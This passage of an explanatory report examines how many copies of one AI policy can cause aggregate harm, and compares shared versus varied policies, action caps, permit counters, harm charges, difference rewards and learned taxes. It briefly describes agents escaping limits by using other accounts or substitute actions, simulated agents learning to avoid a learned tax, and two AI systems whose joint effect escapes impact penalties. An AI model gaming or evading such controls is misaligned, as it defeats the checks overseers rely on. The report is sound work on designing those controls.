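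| Choice of the two firms | Chance that the first firm hires the outstanding candidate | Chance that the second firm does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 60% | 24% | 84% |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other firm uses it, a firm has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding candidate with the algorithm and 36 per cent with its own evaluator. If the other relies on its evaluator, the figures are 56 and 42 per cent. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and together they do worse than if both had used their own evaluators, because a second evaluator could have spotted a candidate whom the first had missed.

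Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either ranking is better on average than the second name on the same ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its competitor does better when the competitor's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold in one standard model of rankings. They also hold when there are three candidates and errors follow a bell curve. In the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

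The losses in their examples are small. Total quality fell by about 4 per cent in one and, in another with three firms, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper) has since set a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. If candidates' values are never negative and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the best arrangement is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the limit rises to five times. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow with the number of firms.

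### Does a single algorithm shut more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt the common objection that, under monoculture, someone rejected by one employer's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a 1 in 3 chance of missing out under either system.

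Separate algorithms can exclude even people whom all of them rank highly. A candidate who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm hires someone else. A shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole social group if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but separate algorithms may be the greater risk if none is that biased. A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find and correct.

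This reply works for jobs because two firms can't hire the same person and each has a certain number of places to fill. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it doesn't apply everywhere. For example, if all film awards used one ranking, the same actor could win them all. Speech recognition is a more serious case. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), someone whose speech every voice assistant misunderstands cannot use the technology at all, and understanding one more person takes nothing from anyone else. Here variety can reduce the number of people shut out, provided the systems do not fail on the same people. In the same research, three models that classified images of skin conditions succeeded or failed together more often than expected on darker skin and slightly less often on lighter skin. Dermatologists showed no such racial difference.

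Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that a single algorithm may explore too little. If the best option does badly at first, everyone who relies on the same record may abandon it, whereas separate groups would each have their own early results. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better of two options more often. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms also did better than a single one of similar quality.

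They also point out that one system can combine information from many. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged all the separate scores led to better hires than either the separate rankings or an ordinary shared one. The same idea could help with the flawed policies. Suppose every copy consults the same three independent variants and follows the majority. The chance that at least two are flawed is 0.03 per cent, and the average square is about 300. This is better than the single policy or the 20 variants, even when one failure would be a disaster, but it costs roughly three times as much to run.

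However, voting, like using variants, relies on the variants' flaws being independent. If the flaws have a correlation of 0.7 because of an occasional common cause, the chance of a flawed majority is about 0.7 per cent, not much better than the original 1 per cent. Voting also doesn't prevent harm from choices that are sound individually but harmful together, so all 1,000 customers would still withdraw their savings on the same morning.

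### How to tell which case applies

Whether one shared policy is safer than many depends mainly on how harm grows with the number of failing copies. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* recommends using many models if danger accelerates as the share of flawed systems rises, and using only the most trusted model if the first few flawed systems do most of the damage.

A developer can turn this into a calculation. Let H(k) be the harm when k copies fail, p the chance that the single policy is flawed and s the chance that each variant is. If flaws are rare and independent, m variants are safer for n copies when

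m × s × H(n/m) < p × H(n).

With 20 equally safe variants, the developer compares 20 times the harm from 50 failing copies with the harm from 1,000. If harm grows with the square, this is 50,000 against 1,000,000, and variety is clearly better. If one failure is enough for disaster, variety is 20 times worse. (The exact figures, 17 and 18 times, allow for the small chance that several variants are flawed.)

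Many harms combine both patterns. Suppose any failure does a fixed amount of damage however many copies fail, as a leak of private data might, and k failing copies add a further k²/200. If all 1,000 copies fail, the added damage is 5,000. Twenty variants are then safer than one shared policy only if the fixed damage is less than about 270, or roughly 5 per cent of 5,000.

A trial can give a fair idea of the harm from 50 copies but not from 1,000. To estimate the harm from 1,000, the developer needs to know how much spare capacity other people have, such as the bank's cash or the tax office's staff, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The effect of variety also depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safeguards that must all fail before a disaster happens. If their failures are perfectly correlated,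 ten protect no better than one. Variety helps there by making failures less correlated, but this is dangerous among agents that can each cause a disaster alone, because it raises the chance that at least one of them will.

An agent may need variety for some decisions and a shared policy for others. If it can move savings and also publish dangerous information, its variants could differ in when they move money but share a single, heavily tested rule about what they may publish.

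## Capping how many copies may take an action

A cap is a fixed limit on how many copies may take a given action within a period. With a cap of 500 in the running example, 500 copies may act and the rest have to wait, so the net result is 1,250 even if all 1,000 would otherwise act on the same morning. Unlike a private coin, a cap holds no copy back until the limit is reached. If only 100 copies are running, they can all act, while the total still stops at 500 if 2,000 are running. The developer therefore has to know how many actions are safe, but not how many copies there are.

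A cap does nothing when too few copies act. If all 1,000 copies follow a shared coin flip, the cap limits the number acting to 500 on heads, and none act on tails. The expected net result is 625, about half of what it would be if each copy flipped its own coin.

Several other limits resemble a cap but have different effects:

| Limit | What it restricts | Result when all 1,000 copies want to act |
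|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500 | Total actions in a period | 500 act, for a net result of 1,250 |
| 500 copies at most | How many copies exist | Also 1,250, but 500 users have no agent for any task |
| One action per copy | How often each copy acts | All 1,000 act, for a net result of 0 |
| Breaker with a trigger of 300 and a cap of 500 | Total actions, once 300 copies have acted | The first 300 act freely and 200 more get permission, for a net result of 1,250 |

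A cap can also slow the spread of a shared mistake. Suppose the 1,000 copies preparing tax returns may file only 50 a day between them. If they all misread the same rule and the tax office notices on the first day, it has 50 faulty returns to correct instead of 1,000, and 50 is as many as its staff can handle. However, the last users must wait 20 days for their returns to be filed.

### From request to permit

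A cap needs some way to count actions and to stop a copy from acting without permission. It could work like this:

1. A copy proposes an action, and code outside the model classifies it, for example as a withdrawal from a certain bank.
2. The code asks a shared counter for a permit. If the counter has issued fewer than 500, it adds one to its count and grants the request. Otherwise it refuses or puts the copy in a queue.
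3. The copy acts.
4. The code returns the permit once the action is over, or the permit expires.

Code can easily recognise a withdrawal when the agent has to use a dedicated payment tool, but this is much harder when the agent clicks through a bank's website as a person would. Suppose the code misses one withdrawal in five. If all 1,000 copies try to withdraw, 200 do so unnoticed and another 500 get permits. The bank can pay only 600 of these 700 withdrawals, so it fails despite the cap.

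In the second step, the counter has to check the total and add to it in a single operation. If two copies both read a count of 499 before either adds to it, both will act.

When a permit should become available again depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A booking site is slow only while it is handling requests, so each permit can go to another copy as soon as a request finishes. A bank is still short of cash after a withdrawal finishes, so those permits have to stay unavailable until the bank has more. Making permits expire stops a crashed copy from holding one forever, but a slow copy may act after its permit has expired and passed to another copy. The bank could prevent this by rejecting expired permits, if it takes part in the scheme.

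If a daily cap of 500 resets at midnight, 500 copies can act just before midnight and another 500 just after. Web services often prevent this with a token bucket, a store of permits that refills at a steady rate. A bucket that holds 100 permits and gains 400 a day allows at most 500 actions in any 24 hours, and only about 100 of them can happen at once.

### One counter or divided quotas

A single counter keeps the total exact, but every action has to wait for a reply. The alternative is to divide the permits in advance. Suppose ten servers each run 100 copies and have 50 permits. The servers don't have to contact each other, but some may run out of permits while others have permits left over. If 80 copies want to act on each of five servers and 20 on each of the others, the total demand equals the 500 permits available, but only 350 copies get one. The net result falls from 1,250 to about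 1,140.

Servers can instead borrow permits from a central counter in blocks of ten, which cuts requests to the counter by about nine tenths. At worst, nine servers each hold ten idle permits while the tenth has to refuse its copies, so 410 copies act and the net result is about 1,210. Dividing the permits among individual copies would give each one half a permit, which in practice means each copy flips its own coin to decide whether to act.

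### When the counter runs late

Some systems count actions only after they happen, or keep several counters that compare totals every few seconds, so the count is always slightly out of date. If it runs 200 actions behind, a cap of 500 lets 700 copies act, and the net result falls from 1,250 to 1,050.

How far the count runs behind depends on how fast the copies are acting. These are the results for a cap of 500 when the count is always two seconds old:

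| Actions per second | Actions missing from the count | Copies that act | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 520 | 1,248 |
| 100 | 200 | 700 | 1,050 |
| 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

The same delay is harmless when few copies are acting but makes the cap useless when many act at once. A trial under ordinary conditions would therefore make the cap look more reliable than it is. Closing the counter early, at 300, would keep the total to 500 when copies act 100 times a second, but only 320 would act on a quiet day, for a net result of 1,088. Having the counter issue permits before the copies act is better, because the number issued is then known.

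### Setting the cap when the threshold is uncertain

When harm grows gradually, the cap doesn't have to be very accurate. In the running example, a cap of 400 or 600 still gives a net result of 1,200.

A threshold requires more care. Suppose the developer's best guess is that the bank can pay 600 withdrawals, with an uncertainty that follows a bell curve. Each withdrawal is worth 5 to a user, and the bank's failure would cost L. Raising the cap by one permit gains 5 but adds a small chance of failure. The best cap c is where these are equal,

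5 = L × f(c),

where f(c) is the chance that the bank fails at exactly that withdrawal. When every copy wants to act, this gives the following caps:

| Uncertainty about the threshold (standard deviation) | Failure costs 10,000 | Failure costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 withdrawals | 482 | 441 |
| 100 withdrawals | 396 | 304 |

Doubling the uncertainty about the threshold lowers the cap more than making the failure ten times as costly does. Asking the bank how much cash it holds could therefore help users a good deal, because a developer who knows the threshold can safely issue more permits.

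### Who gets the permits

So far the action has been worth 5 to every user, and it has not mattered who gets a permit. Suppose instead that it is worth 8 to half the users and 2 to the other half. If a lottery hands out the 500 permits, the average value is still 5 and the net result is 1,250. If the permits go to the users who gain most, the net result is 2,750. If they go to the first copies to request them, and those copies serve the users who gain least, the net result is −250.

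First come, first served is simple, but it favors copies with fast connections and encourages copies to request permits they may not need. If half the permits go unused, the net result in the original example falls to about 940. A short expiry time returns unused permits sooner. In a lottery, the counter collects requests for a while and then draws the winners, so requesting early gives no advantage.

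Giving priority to urgent cases could work better than a lottery, but every copy has a reason to call its user's case urgent, so the developer would need evidence, such as a bill due that day. In an auction, users show how much they value the action by paying for it, which makes the cap work much like a charge. However, a rich user may outbid a poor one who needs the money more.

### Limits per person at a conference and a funding agency

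Two institutions at risk of being overwhelmed by AI-written submissions capped the number per person rather than the total. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 conference. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and a flood of papers would make meaningful discussion among reviewers impossible. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

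STOC later listed 1,665 papers. At five papers each, as few as 333 people could have written them, and the rule does not limit how many people submit. Some of these papers may no longer be under review, because STOC treats any paper without an explanatory video by 16 November as withdrawn (*Author Video Instructions*).

The limit may still have kept STOC's total lower than it would have been without it. STOC's submissions more than doubled, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50 and 66 per cent. But STOC introduced several other rules at the same time, so there is no way to isolate the limit's effect. A cap of 800 on total submissions would have worked, but the organisers would have had to turn away 865 papers unread.

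The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has a similar rule. It accepts at most six applications a year from each lead investigator, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. The NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3 per cent of applicants had submitted more than six in 2024, so nearly everyone else could still submit more than before.

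The total then reached a record. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, with small-business applications still to come. The limit applied to both rounds, according to the dates in UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Review panels now discuss 30 to 35 per cent of applications in most meetings, down from about half. They first cut back because a 2025 lapse in government funding had made them miss many meetings, but NIH is continuing the cuts because of the number of applications. All applicants therefore get a less thorough review, including those who submit only one application.

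A developer's limit per copy or per account has the same weakness. It can stop one faulty copy from making thousands of requests, but thousands of copies can still make one request each without any of them reaching the limit.

### Actions, accounts and firms that escape the count

A cap on the total can also fail if copies can do the same thing under another name. The NIH rule counts only applications on which someone is a lead investigator. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that people can appear on any number of other applications as co-investigators or mentors. A group at its limit could therefore name a different member as lead investigator.

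Likewise, copies that cannot get a permit to transfer savings to another bank might put the money in an investment fund or pay off a loan early, which also takes cash out of the bank. If 300 of the 500 refused copies in the running example do this, 800 act and the net result drops to 800. It is safer to cap what the actions use up, in this case cash leaving the bank, than to cap one named action. A cap on cash also accounts for the size of each withdrawal, which a cap on the number of withdrawals does not.

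If one user has many accounts, a cap on the total still holds, but that user may get more than their share of the permits. In a lottery where each request has a 50 per cent chance, a user with five accounts gets at least one permit 97 per cent of the time. Someone with enough accounts could take every permit. Preventing this requires checking who is behind each account. STOC has a simple form of this check. It requires all listed authors to be human, so nobody can get five more submissions by naming an AI as a co-author.

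A cap is hardest to enforce across rival firms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can impose controls on all of them, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents join. On the open internet, no central authority can impose controls on every agent.

Suppose two firms each run 1,000 copies that use the same resource, and their users share the harm equally. Together they would do best with 250 permits each, for a net result of 625 per firm. But if one firm keeps to 250, the other can raise its cap to 750 and double its own users' net result to 1,250, while the first firm's users end up at −1,250. If a and b are the two caps, the first firm's users get

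5a − (a + b)²/400.

This is highest when a + b = 1,000, and the same is true for the other firm. When each firm sets the best cap for its own users, 1,000 copies act in total and the combined net result is 0, which is no better than the 1,000 copies in the running example did without a cap.

The bank or booking site is often better placed to keep the count, since every firm's agents have to go through it. Many web services already limit how many requests they accept. However, a bank that announces a limit on withdrawals may frighten its customers into withdrawing sooner.

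### The rush before a limit closes

Stock exchanges have long faced this danger with their circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to trade before it. Economists call this the magnet effect because the limit seems to pull the price towards it.

China introduced such a rule in January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. On the first trading day, the index hit the 5 per cent limit at 1:12 pm. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the market had closed for the day. Three days later, the market closed at 9:58 am, and regulators then suspended the rule.

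In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second trading records for contracts tied to Chinese share indexes. As the index fell towards a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, although ordinary volatility did not rise. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the number of offers available to them did not increase. This pattern did not appear during an equally large fall in a comparison period without circuit breakers, which strengthens the case for a magnet effect. However, the circuit-breaker rule lasted only four trading days.

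American data also fit the idea. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes work by Hui Chen of MIT and colleagues on a heavily traded US index contract between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a halt, trading increased and volatility rose faster and faster. In their model, investors sell early because they fear being unable to sell during the halt. But bad news can also increase trading and push prices towards the limit, so the pattern alone does not prove that the breaker caused the rush.

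Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed as prices neared the limit. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* summarises an industry study which found that traders also held back before market-wide halts. The federation represents exchanges that run circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result, but Clapham found a similar pattern in a much larger sample.

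The length of the halt may explain much of the difference, since missing a few minutes of trading costs little, while being unable to sell until the next day can be very expensive. The quality of traders' information may matter too. *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which breakers could have perverse effects when traders had poor information about the true state of the market. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) uses a model to show that a well-set breaker can prevent runs that start only because traders fear a future shortage of buyers. The breaker it proposes is strictest when a needless run would do the most damage.

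Copies that share a policy could produce an especially sharp rush. If each can see that 450 of the day's 500 permits are gone, they may all decide at the same moment to act, including those whose users would have been content to wait a week. The rush would also make a delayed counter fall further behind, so the cap would fail when demand was highest.

This is a problem for a cautious developer who sets a low cap because the threshold is uncertain. If about 300 copies would act on a normal day, a cap of 304 leaves the population close to the limit every day. Chen similarly warns that a market limit too tight for normal volatility is likely to backfire.

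Hiding the number of remaining permits might not change much, since Clapham's results were the same whether or not traders knew the price limits. A lottery removes the reason to hurry, and so does a queue that guarantees each refused copy a place the next day. Even a fixed closing time can draw a crowd. Stock trading surges in the minutes before the market closes, and Kellogg Insight's *Why markets need a break* reports that this is good for traders, because trading is easier when many others are buying and selling. Customers withdrawing from a bank don't benefit from a crowd in this way, because they all want the same cash.

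### What a cap costs

In the running example, the cap prevents 500 actions that would each have been worth 5 to a user. Users as a whole are better off, but those 500 lose that benefit. If the harm resets each day, a queue turns most of this loss into a delay. Half the copies act on the first day and half on the second, for a total net result of 2,500. The queue is still little help to a user whose payment is due on the first day.

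Asking for a permit also takes time. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters for a bank transfer, but it could make a trading agent miss its price. A developer can require permits only for the few actions that are dangerous when many copies take them.

The counter can fail. If the software then lets either every copy act or none, the net result in the running example is 0. A better fallback is for each copy to flip a private coin, with a probability based on the last known number of copies. With 1,000 copies and fair coins, the expected net result is about 1,249, so a broken counter would barely reduce the net result.

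## Charging each copy for its share of the total harm

A cap keeps the number of actions at a safe level, but its permits may go to users who hardly need them. Charging each copy for the harm its action adds lets it decide for itself whether to act, and it will do so only when the action is worth more to its user than the charge.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, whose examples included industrial smoke. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage the smoke does to other people, so the factory makes too much smoke. The remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, the extra harm that one more unit does to others.

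### Deriving the charge

In the running example, k copies together cause a harm of k²/200. The last of them to act adds

k²/200 − (k − 1)²/200 = (2k − 1)/200,

or roughly k/100. The right charge is this extra harm at the best total, which depends on what the action is worth to the users.

Suppose the action's worth ranges evenly from 0 to 10 across the 1,000 copies. If the k copies with the most to gain act, the last of them gains about 10 − k/100. Another action is worthwhile until this gain equals the extra harm it causes, k/100. This happens when 500 copies act and both amounts are 5, so the charge should be 5. The 500 copies that act gain an average of 7.5 each, or 3,750 in total. Subtracting the total harm of 1,250 leaves a net benefit of 2,500.

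| Rule | Copies acting | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cap of 500, filled by lottery | 500 | 1,250 |
| Charge equal to the average harm (3.33) | 667 | 2,222 |
| Charge equal to the extra harm (5) | 500 | 2,500 |

The payments don't reduce the net result, because someone receives them. The developer could, for example, give every user an equal share of the money whether or not their copy acted.

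The third row shows the result of dividing the total harm equally among the copies that caused it. This mistake is natural because an equal split seems fair, but it charges each copy only k/200, half of the extra harm that copy adds. Copies then keep joining until 10 − k/100 equals k/200, at 667 copies.

Copies that suffer the harm themselves still make the same mistake if they aren't charged. Each of k agents on a slow booking site waits k/200, so it bears the average harm but not the delay it causes the others. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) analyzes a similar case where the value of a trip ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the delay equals the fraction of people who travel. Without a toll, the half who value the trip most travel, for a total benefit of 1/8. The right toll reduces the travelers to the top third and raises the total benefit to 1/6.

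Such a toll has to cover only the delay an agent causes to others. For x agents, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives the toll as x − 1 times the delay that one agent adds for each of the others. With 500 agents on the booking site, this is 499/200, or about 2.5. Each agent's own wait accounts for the other half of the charge of 5.

More capable agents would not remove the need for a toll. In Pigou's example, one road always takes an hour and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Everyone chooses the second road, and the average trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such a gap between independent learners and a central planner as "the system working as specified", so the remedy is a toll, not a better optimizer.

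Charging each copy for the extra harm it would add, calculated from yesterday's total, can make the total swing from one extreme to the other. If all 1,000 copies acted yesterday, today's charge is 10 and none act. Tomorrow's charge is then 0, and all of them act again. If the developer moves the charge only halfway towards the new figure each day, a charge that starts at 0 rises to 5 after the first day and stays there.

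### A price at run time or a penalty in training

With a run-time price, software quotes the current charge while the copies are running. Each copy decides whether to pay, and the payment comes from the user's account or a budget of internal points. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) uses such a price to route queries among different language models. The price of each model is its fee plus the cost of the delay that another query would cause, including the delay to other users' jobs. Once these prices are set, the cheapest route for each type of job can be found separately.

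The alternative is to subtract the charge from the reward during training, so that the policy learns to act only when the benefit exceeds 5. Nobody then has to quote or collect the charge. A small simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) illustrates this kind of training. An agent rewarded only for speed in reaching its goal learned to pollute along the way. When the researchers added a subsidy, the agent increasingly took a detour that cleaned up the pollution.

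A penalty learned in training is right only for the population the developer calculated it for. If the number of copies doubles to 2,000 with the same range of values, the trained policy still acts whenever the action is worth more than 5, so 1,000 copies act and the net result is 2,500. The best charge is now 6.67. With that charge, 667 copies act and the net result is 3,333. Software can raise a run-time charge to that level within minutes, but changing a trained penalty requires retraining the model.

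AI safety researchers have also studied penalties for an agent's side effects. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) reports that most of this work concerns a single agent. In the running example, the penalty would be about 5 if measured with 500 copies acting, but only 0.005 if measured with no other copies acting, which is too small to hold any copy back. The penalty therefore has to take the other copies into account.

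*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) exploits this gap. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. The designers measure each system's impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each output counts as having almost no impact, but the two outputs together deflect the asteroid. A harmful joint effect could escape the penalties in the same way.

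### When every copy values the action alike

Suppose again that the action is worth exactly 5 to every user. All 1,000 copies act if the charge is 4.99, and none act if it is 5.01. The net result is 0 either way. At exactly 5 each copy is indifferent, and identical copies may well all make the same choice.

The developer could instead charge each copy afterwards for the extra harm its action added at the actual total. If the copies expect few others to act, they all act, and each is charged about 10 for an action worth 5. If they expect many others to act, none do, and each misses a benefit larger than the charge would have been. The only common rule that no copy would want to abandon is to act with probability one half, using a private random draw. The expected charge is then exactly 5, and the expected net result is 1,248.75. But the charge gives no copy a positive reason to choose one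 half, because when the others do so, acting and holding back have the same expected value.

A cap gives 1,250 immediately. A price can match it if copies buy one at a time and the price rises by 0.01 after each sale, because the 501st copy will refuse to pay. This arrangement is close to issuing permits.

A flat price depends on differences between copies to hold some back while others act. The smaller the differences, the more accurate the price has to be. In each row of this table, the action is worth 5 on average:

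| Worth of the action | Net result with a charge of 5 | Net result with a charge of 5.5 | Net result with a cap of 500, filled by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | 2,500 | 2,475 | 1,250 |
| Evenly from 4 to 6 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 1,250 |
| Evenly from 4.5 to 5.5 | 1,375 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Exactly 5 | 0 if all copies settle the tie alike | 0 | 1,250 |

Copies of one policy can still differ in this way because their users have different needs, but only if the policy reflects those differences in how it values each errand. If it treats nearly every errand as urgent, the copies' values will be so close together that a small error in the charge makes all of them act or none.

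Charging by time of day has a similar weakness. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) explains that in the standard model of rush-hour traffic, a continuously varying toll removes the queue and halves the total cost. The toll makes different departure times equally attractive and relies on drivers to spread out among them, but identical copies might all pick the same minute.

### Prices against caps when values are uncertain

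In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman examined when a planner should set a price and when it should set a quantity. He showed that the two give the same result if the planner knows everything, but differ when it is uncertain. A set quantity stays fixed even if circumstances change, while a price lets the quantity move, sometimes too far.

Apply this to a charge and a cap. Let v be how fast the worth of one more action falls as the total grows, and h how fast the extra harm rises. Suppose every user's value may shift up or down by the same unpredictable amount, with variance σ². If the cap's permits go to the users who gain most, the expected advantage of the charge over the cap is

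σ²(v − h)/(2v²).

When values range from 0 to 10, v and h are both 0.01, so neither method has an advantage. For example, if news raises every value by 1, a charge of 5 lets 600 copies act, while the cap still allows 500. The best number of copies is now 550, and both methods net 3,000, only 25 below the maximum.

When values range only from 4 to 6, v falls to 0.002 and the cap does better than the charge. If every value rises by 0.5, the charge lets 750 copies act and nets 1,500. A cap of 500 nets 1,750 if the permits go to the users with the highest values. If a lottery assigned the permits, the cap would also net only 1,500, because it would no longer select those users.

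A threshold favours the cap more strongly, because crossing it causes a jump in harm. Suppose the bank that can pay 600 withdrawals has 1,000 customers, and the values they place on withdrawing are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A charge of 4 brings exactly 600 withdrawals, but if every value rises by 0.1, ten more customers withdraw and the bank fails. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. It is safer to order that number than to offer a price that may bring a different number.

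Weitzman also considered many producers whose costs have a correlation of r. With n producers, the effect of h is multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n, which is exactly 1 divided by the effective number of copies. Writing N for that number, the advantage of the price becomes

σ²(v − h/N)/(2v²),

where σ² is now the variance for each producer, and v describes what happens when they all expand together. With 1,000 independent producers, h counts for only a thousandth as much, and the price nearly always wins. At a correlation of 0.1 it counts for about a tenth, and at 1 it counts in full. Weitzman expected a correlation close to 1 among producers that are much alike and use similar technology, which is a fair description of copies of one policy.

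The formula assumes producers choose how much to make, whereas each copy in the running example either acts or doesn't. But in both cases, a price is valuable because it separates those who can easily cut back from those who can't, and it does this less when they all change together.

Weitzman also observes that finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity, so a developer that charges its copies still has to estimate the harm. He adds that large companies rarely use prices to allocate resources internally, which is relevant to a developer that controls all its copies. Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale and went back to ordinary planning.

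### Difference rewards

Researchers who train groups of agents found their own version of the Pigouvian charge, called a difference reward. It gives each agent the group's total result minus what the total would have been without that agent. When k copies act in the running example, each receives 5 − (2k − 1)/200, which is its benefit minus the extra harm it causes.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this in a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night went best with six visitors. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the agents, with these typical results after 2,000 simulated weeks:

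| What each agent received | Average result for the group |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's result | 3.25 |
| The whole group's result | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

Agents that received an equal share spread themselves evenly over the week, about 24 a night, so every night was overcrowded. This repeats the average-harm mistake. With the difference reward, six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 came on the seventh. That arrangement is best for the group as a whole, but it leaves the 132 with an overcrowded night.

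Rewarding every agent with the group's result also led to the best arrangement, but it took more than 30 times as long because that reward was too noisy for an agent to tell how its own choice had affected the result. Similarly, if each copy in the running example acts nine times in ten, the net result typically varies by about 38 from chance alone, while one copy's choice changes it by about 4.

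Wolpert and colleagues' agents each learned from their own experience, so they could form different habits. Copies of one policy all learn the same thing in training. A difference reward can train them to act with a certain probability or to follow a rule that depends on the user's needs, but it can't train 36 of them to come on quiet nights and 132 to crowd together unless something in their inputs distinguishes one copy from another.

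Difference rewards also fail beyond a threshold. If exactly 601 customers withdraw from the bank that can pay 600, each gets the blame for the entire failure, because the bank would have survived with one fewer withdrawal. If 700 withdraw, the bank would have failed even with one fewer, so each customer's share of the blame is zero and the training signal disappears when the crowd is largest.

Harm that levels off causes a milder form of this problem. Rustagi and Saisubramanian studied robots that do no harm alone but can block a corridor or damage coral together. When ten robots already block a corridor, removing one hardly reduces the harm. For each robot, their method calculates how much lower the joint penalty could have been if that robot had, for example, carried a smaller box. It then scales these amounts so that the robots' penalties add up to the joint penalty.

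In a test with two real robots, this method reduced harmful encounters from 40 to 10 per cent, while a version of the difference reward reduced them only to 39 per cent. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it also included a model trained to predict penalties in new situations. Making the penalties add up to the total harm would also set them too low in the running example. At the best total, the 500 acting copies cause harm of 1,250, so each would be charged 2.5, the average harm, instead of the 5 needed to keep the other copies from acting.

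Current work on teams of language models uses similar comparisons to divide credit for a shared task. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that once agents interact, an agent's contribution depends on which others are present. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), such comparisons help prevent free-riding, but estimating them directly takes too much computation when models write long texts. The paper proposes approximations that require less. A charge for aggregate harm can avoid much of this computation. If the harm depends only on how many copies act, each copy's share can be calculated from that number with a formula.

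### Taxes that a planner learns

When nobody has a formula for the harm, a central planner can try to learn the right charges. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a planner alongside the agents it taxed. At each step the planner observes the situation and everyone's actions, then sets taxes and allowances. Its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it learns to tax behaviour that lowers the total and subsidize behaviour that raises it.

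In one test, two or three agents had to escape from a room. Opening the door earned 10 points, but only if one or two others gave up a point each to pull a lever. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely, while agents with the learned taxes reached the best possible total in a single step.

In a harder game, agents earned points by picking apples, which stopped growing unless someone cleaned up waste for no reward. With five agents, two became full-time pickers and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, and two did both jobs. The learned taxes again led to better totals than the other methods.

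These results show that a planner can discover useful charges without a formula, but they cover only groups of two to five agents, each of which learned separately, as in the bar experiment. The proof that the planner's taxes match the ideal ones leaves out the agents' influence on one another, which is the main difficulty with aggregate harm.

The earlier AI Economist system used a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner matched the known best tax in a simple case. In a richer simulation with four agents, its taxes raised total welfare 8 per cent above the level reached with a standard formula. The more skilled agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods, so a learned charge has to adjust as agents learn to avoid it.

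### A freight market with similar agents

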